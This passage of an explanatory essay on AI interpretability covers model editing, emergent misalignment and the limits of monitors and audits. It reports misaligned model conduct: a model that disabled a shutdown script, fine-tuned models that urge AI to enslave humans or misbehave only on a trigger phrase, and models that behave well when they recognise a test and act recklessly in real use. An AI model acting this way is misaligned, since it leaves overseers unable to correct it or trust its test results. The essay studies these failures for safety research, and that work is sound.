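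Those two figures have very different consequences. Suppose a monitor can recognise 90% of a model's concepts, and detects each of these 90% of the times the model uses it. The model then uses one concept to deceive people on ten occasions. If the monitor can recognise that concept and its misses are independent, it has a one in 10 billion chance of missing all ten. If it can't recognise the concept, it misses every one. The overall chance of missing the deception is therefore about 10%, and watching a thousand more occasions would barely reduce it. An alarm from this monitor could be strong evidence of a problem, provided false alarms are rare, but the absence of an alarm would be much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

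### Changing a rule and changing a weight

People with a partial description of a network may also be tempted to edit it where they think they have found a rule. In the past-tense program, editing the "went" rule can only affect the verb "go", because the rule's condition limits it to that verb. Digital's engineers found XCON hard to maintain, but they could trace which orders used a rule. A weight in a network, by contrast, has no written condition that limits when it applies.

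The simplest edit to a single layer shows what happens instead. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. For an input vector k, which represents the Eiffel Tower, the output is Wk. An editor wants the output to be v, which represents Rome. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (k·k)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row, and k·k is the square of its length. For any other input x, the output then changes by:

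(v − Wk) × (k·x) ÷ (k·k)

If x is at right angles to k, the change is zero. If x has the same length as k and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, x gets a fifth of the change intended for the Eiffel Tower. In a network with superposition, many features are not at right angles, so the edit can also affect unrelated inputs. ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, uses a refined version of this formula designed to disturb typical inputs as little as possible.

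An edit can also fail to change other facts that follow from it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), with a benchmark of 5,000 factual edits. For example, a model edited to state that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also state that Jack is the brother of Johnny's daughter, Lily-Rose. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such changes consistently, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. A rule-based system that stores each person's father and the rule "people with the same father are siblings" would update Jack's siblings automatically.

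Finding where a model stores a fact may not identify the best place to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared the layers where a standard tracing method located facts with the layers where edits worked best. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing a layer to edit. The tracing may still be right, because an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. Whether a model uses a layer for a fact and whether editing that layer will change the fact cleanly therefore need separate tests.

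### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples, can have much broader side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. In some, it recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

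The insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect, because the broad misalignment did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. In another version, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the misalignment.

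The rule "When asked for code, the model writes insecure code" accurately describes part of the fine-tuned model's behavior, but it doesn't predict what the model says about ruling the world. Refusal tests can also miss the change. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse directly harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

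The same paper describes later experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports had similar effects on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A single "rank-1 adapter" was enough, which shows that a small change to the weights can cause a broad change in behaviour. Like the Eiffel Tower edit, the adapter multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a weight matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, this means adjusting 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

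Researchers may be able to predict some of these side effects. The misalignment varies across questions, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also found moderate to high similarity between the shifts that fine-tuning caused in the model's activity on the training prompts and on the test questions. That fits the idea that one change to the network affects both, although similarity alone doesn't show which part of the shift makes the answers worse. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

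### Should researchers aim for a complete description?

Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants interpretability to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance on a known range of inputs, but this claim must hold in the worst case, including on inputs unlike any the model has processed before. Nobody can check every possible pattern of activity, because the number grows exponentially with the size of the network. With a complete list of features, researchers might instead be able to go through the features and the connections between them, and check that no circuit for lying exists.

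Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as a main reason to solve superposition. With a complete list of features, researchers could also look for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues add that understanding a model on a narrow range of inputs, where the active features may be at right angles, would not be enough. A safety claim has to hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it.

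Even a complete list of a model's features would not be enough to rule out lying, because researchers would also have to know how the features combine. A model with no feature for lying could still lie if a feature for what the user wants to hear outweighed a feature for the true answer. Elhage and colleagues call the list a significant step towards safety claims of this kind, and Olah describes the whole idea as vague and highly speculative.

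The number of features is another problem. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, the company had found about 3% of the features. Olah's answer is that features often come in families. If a model has a feature for each of 10,000 words in each of 20 languages, the phrase "word X in language Y" describes all 200,000 of them.

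Amodei's goal is closer to medical diagnosis than to proof. He wants an "MRI for AI" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and he gave 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting most of them. He argues that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to find problems. He cites an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. But these teams knew there was a flaw, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a new model doesn't know whether the model has no flaws or the audit missed them.

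Hendrycks and Hiscott argued a month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), that building up from neurons and circuits is the wrong approach. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and a language model is also a complex system, whose behaviour depends on countless weak connections. They doubt that a short explanation can capture a model whose weights take up terabytes. Reducing the model to a few core features would lose the edge cases, where the risks often are. They also cite a DeepMind study of a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The work took months, and the components the researchers found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

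Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing whole layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation. They add that Amodei's comparison to an MRI scan supports their approach better than his, since an MRI shows activity in regions of the brain and cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

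Olah had already given a reason to distrust searches that start from a high-level idea, and the false dog detector shows how easily they turn up supporting evidence. Elhage and colleagues warn that superposition can make unrelated features look similar, so a pattern that resembles known examples of deception may have nothing to do with deception. The argument about edge cases also applies to representation engineering, because a pattern that makes a model more honest on the tested questions is also a partial rule, with exceptions that may be just as hard to find. But someone who only wants fewer dishonest answers to one kind of question can test whether the method works without explaining the whole model.

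Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar practical conclusion in its 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its goal, partly because progress had been disappointing. For example, its researchers had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of input, but this was largely false. The team now chooses a concrete problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges its understanding by whether it helps with that problem.

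One of these problems concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a test environment. The instructions told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence for the cause of the behaviour in that environment, and the researchers obtained it without examining the model's neurons. It doesn't rule out a model resisting shutdown for another reason elsewhere.

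In response to Olah and Amodei, the team argues that interpretability's useful results so far have come from very incomplete understanding. It doesn't claim that more ambitious work should stop, and it concedes that open-ended research may produce the most important breakthroughs. The strongest argument for continuing that research is that success on chosen problems can't by itself support an absence claim, because a team can fix a hundred known problems without learning whether a model has another that nobody has thought of.

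### What Anthropic's safety reports claim

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. The company's internal analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Such analyses can support a presence claim, that the model's activity carries information about breaking rules, but whether "aware" is the right word for that is a separate question. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 contains a similar claim, that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage".

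In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in plain English, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they used this method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so they checked these cases with independent methods. The checks support the cases found but don't show how many others the descriptions missed.

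A tool that examines only part of a network also can't show that something is absent from the whole. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, at one point late in training. If this autoencoder has no feature for some kind of deception, the model may still represent it in another layer, or in a form the autoencoder doesn't separate out.

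Anthropic states its claims that a problem is absent as probabilities, and it bases them on more than evidence from inside the model. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unnoticed severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". The report gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

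Combining such arguments raises the same problem as combining MYCIN's certainty factors. Suppose four checks each miss a serious problem 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss it only 0.16% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as the model recognising that people are testing it, the figure is 20%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from their behaviour. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises a similar concern about an earlier model. Many of the automated evaluators belonged to that model's own family, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions.

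New evidence has already changed one of these assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the assessment at "low". A probability can be revised in this way, but a single serious exception would refute a claim that a model will never cause such harm.

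### What a report of a rule should state

Readers could judge claims like these more easily if researchers stated each rule's domain, its coverage, how the network selects it, how its effect combines with those of other rules, and what it leaves unexplained. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains a claim that could be judged this way. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The explanation given is that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

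| Item | What readers need to know | The claim about Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The inputs on which the rule holds | Anthropic's alignment tests, for this one model |
| Coverage | The share of relevant inputs in that domain | The 0% and 8% are rates on tests. To apply them to everyday use, readers would need to know how closely the tests resemble it. |
| Selection | What determines whether the rule applies | Whether the model takes a situation for a test. Examples of real requests that it mistakes for tests, and the reverse, would make this more precise. |
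| Combination | How the effect combines with other influences | The rise may depend on how strongly the team subtracted the direction. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would show how much of it comes from simply disturbing the model. |
| Residual | What the rule leaves out | The subtraction only partly removed the problem, so some recognition of tests may remain. |

The experiment supports the claim that recognising tests reduces misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5, at least on these tests. It doesn't establish that the model misbehaves 8% of the time when it believes a situation is real. The true rate could be higher if some recognition remained, or lower if the subtraction itself caused some of the bad behaviour.
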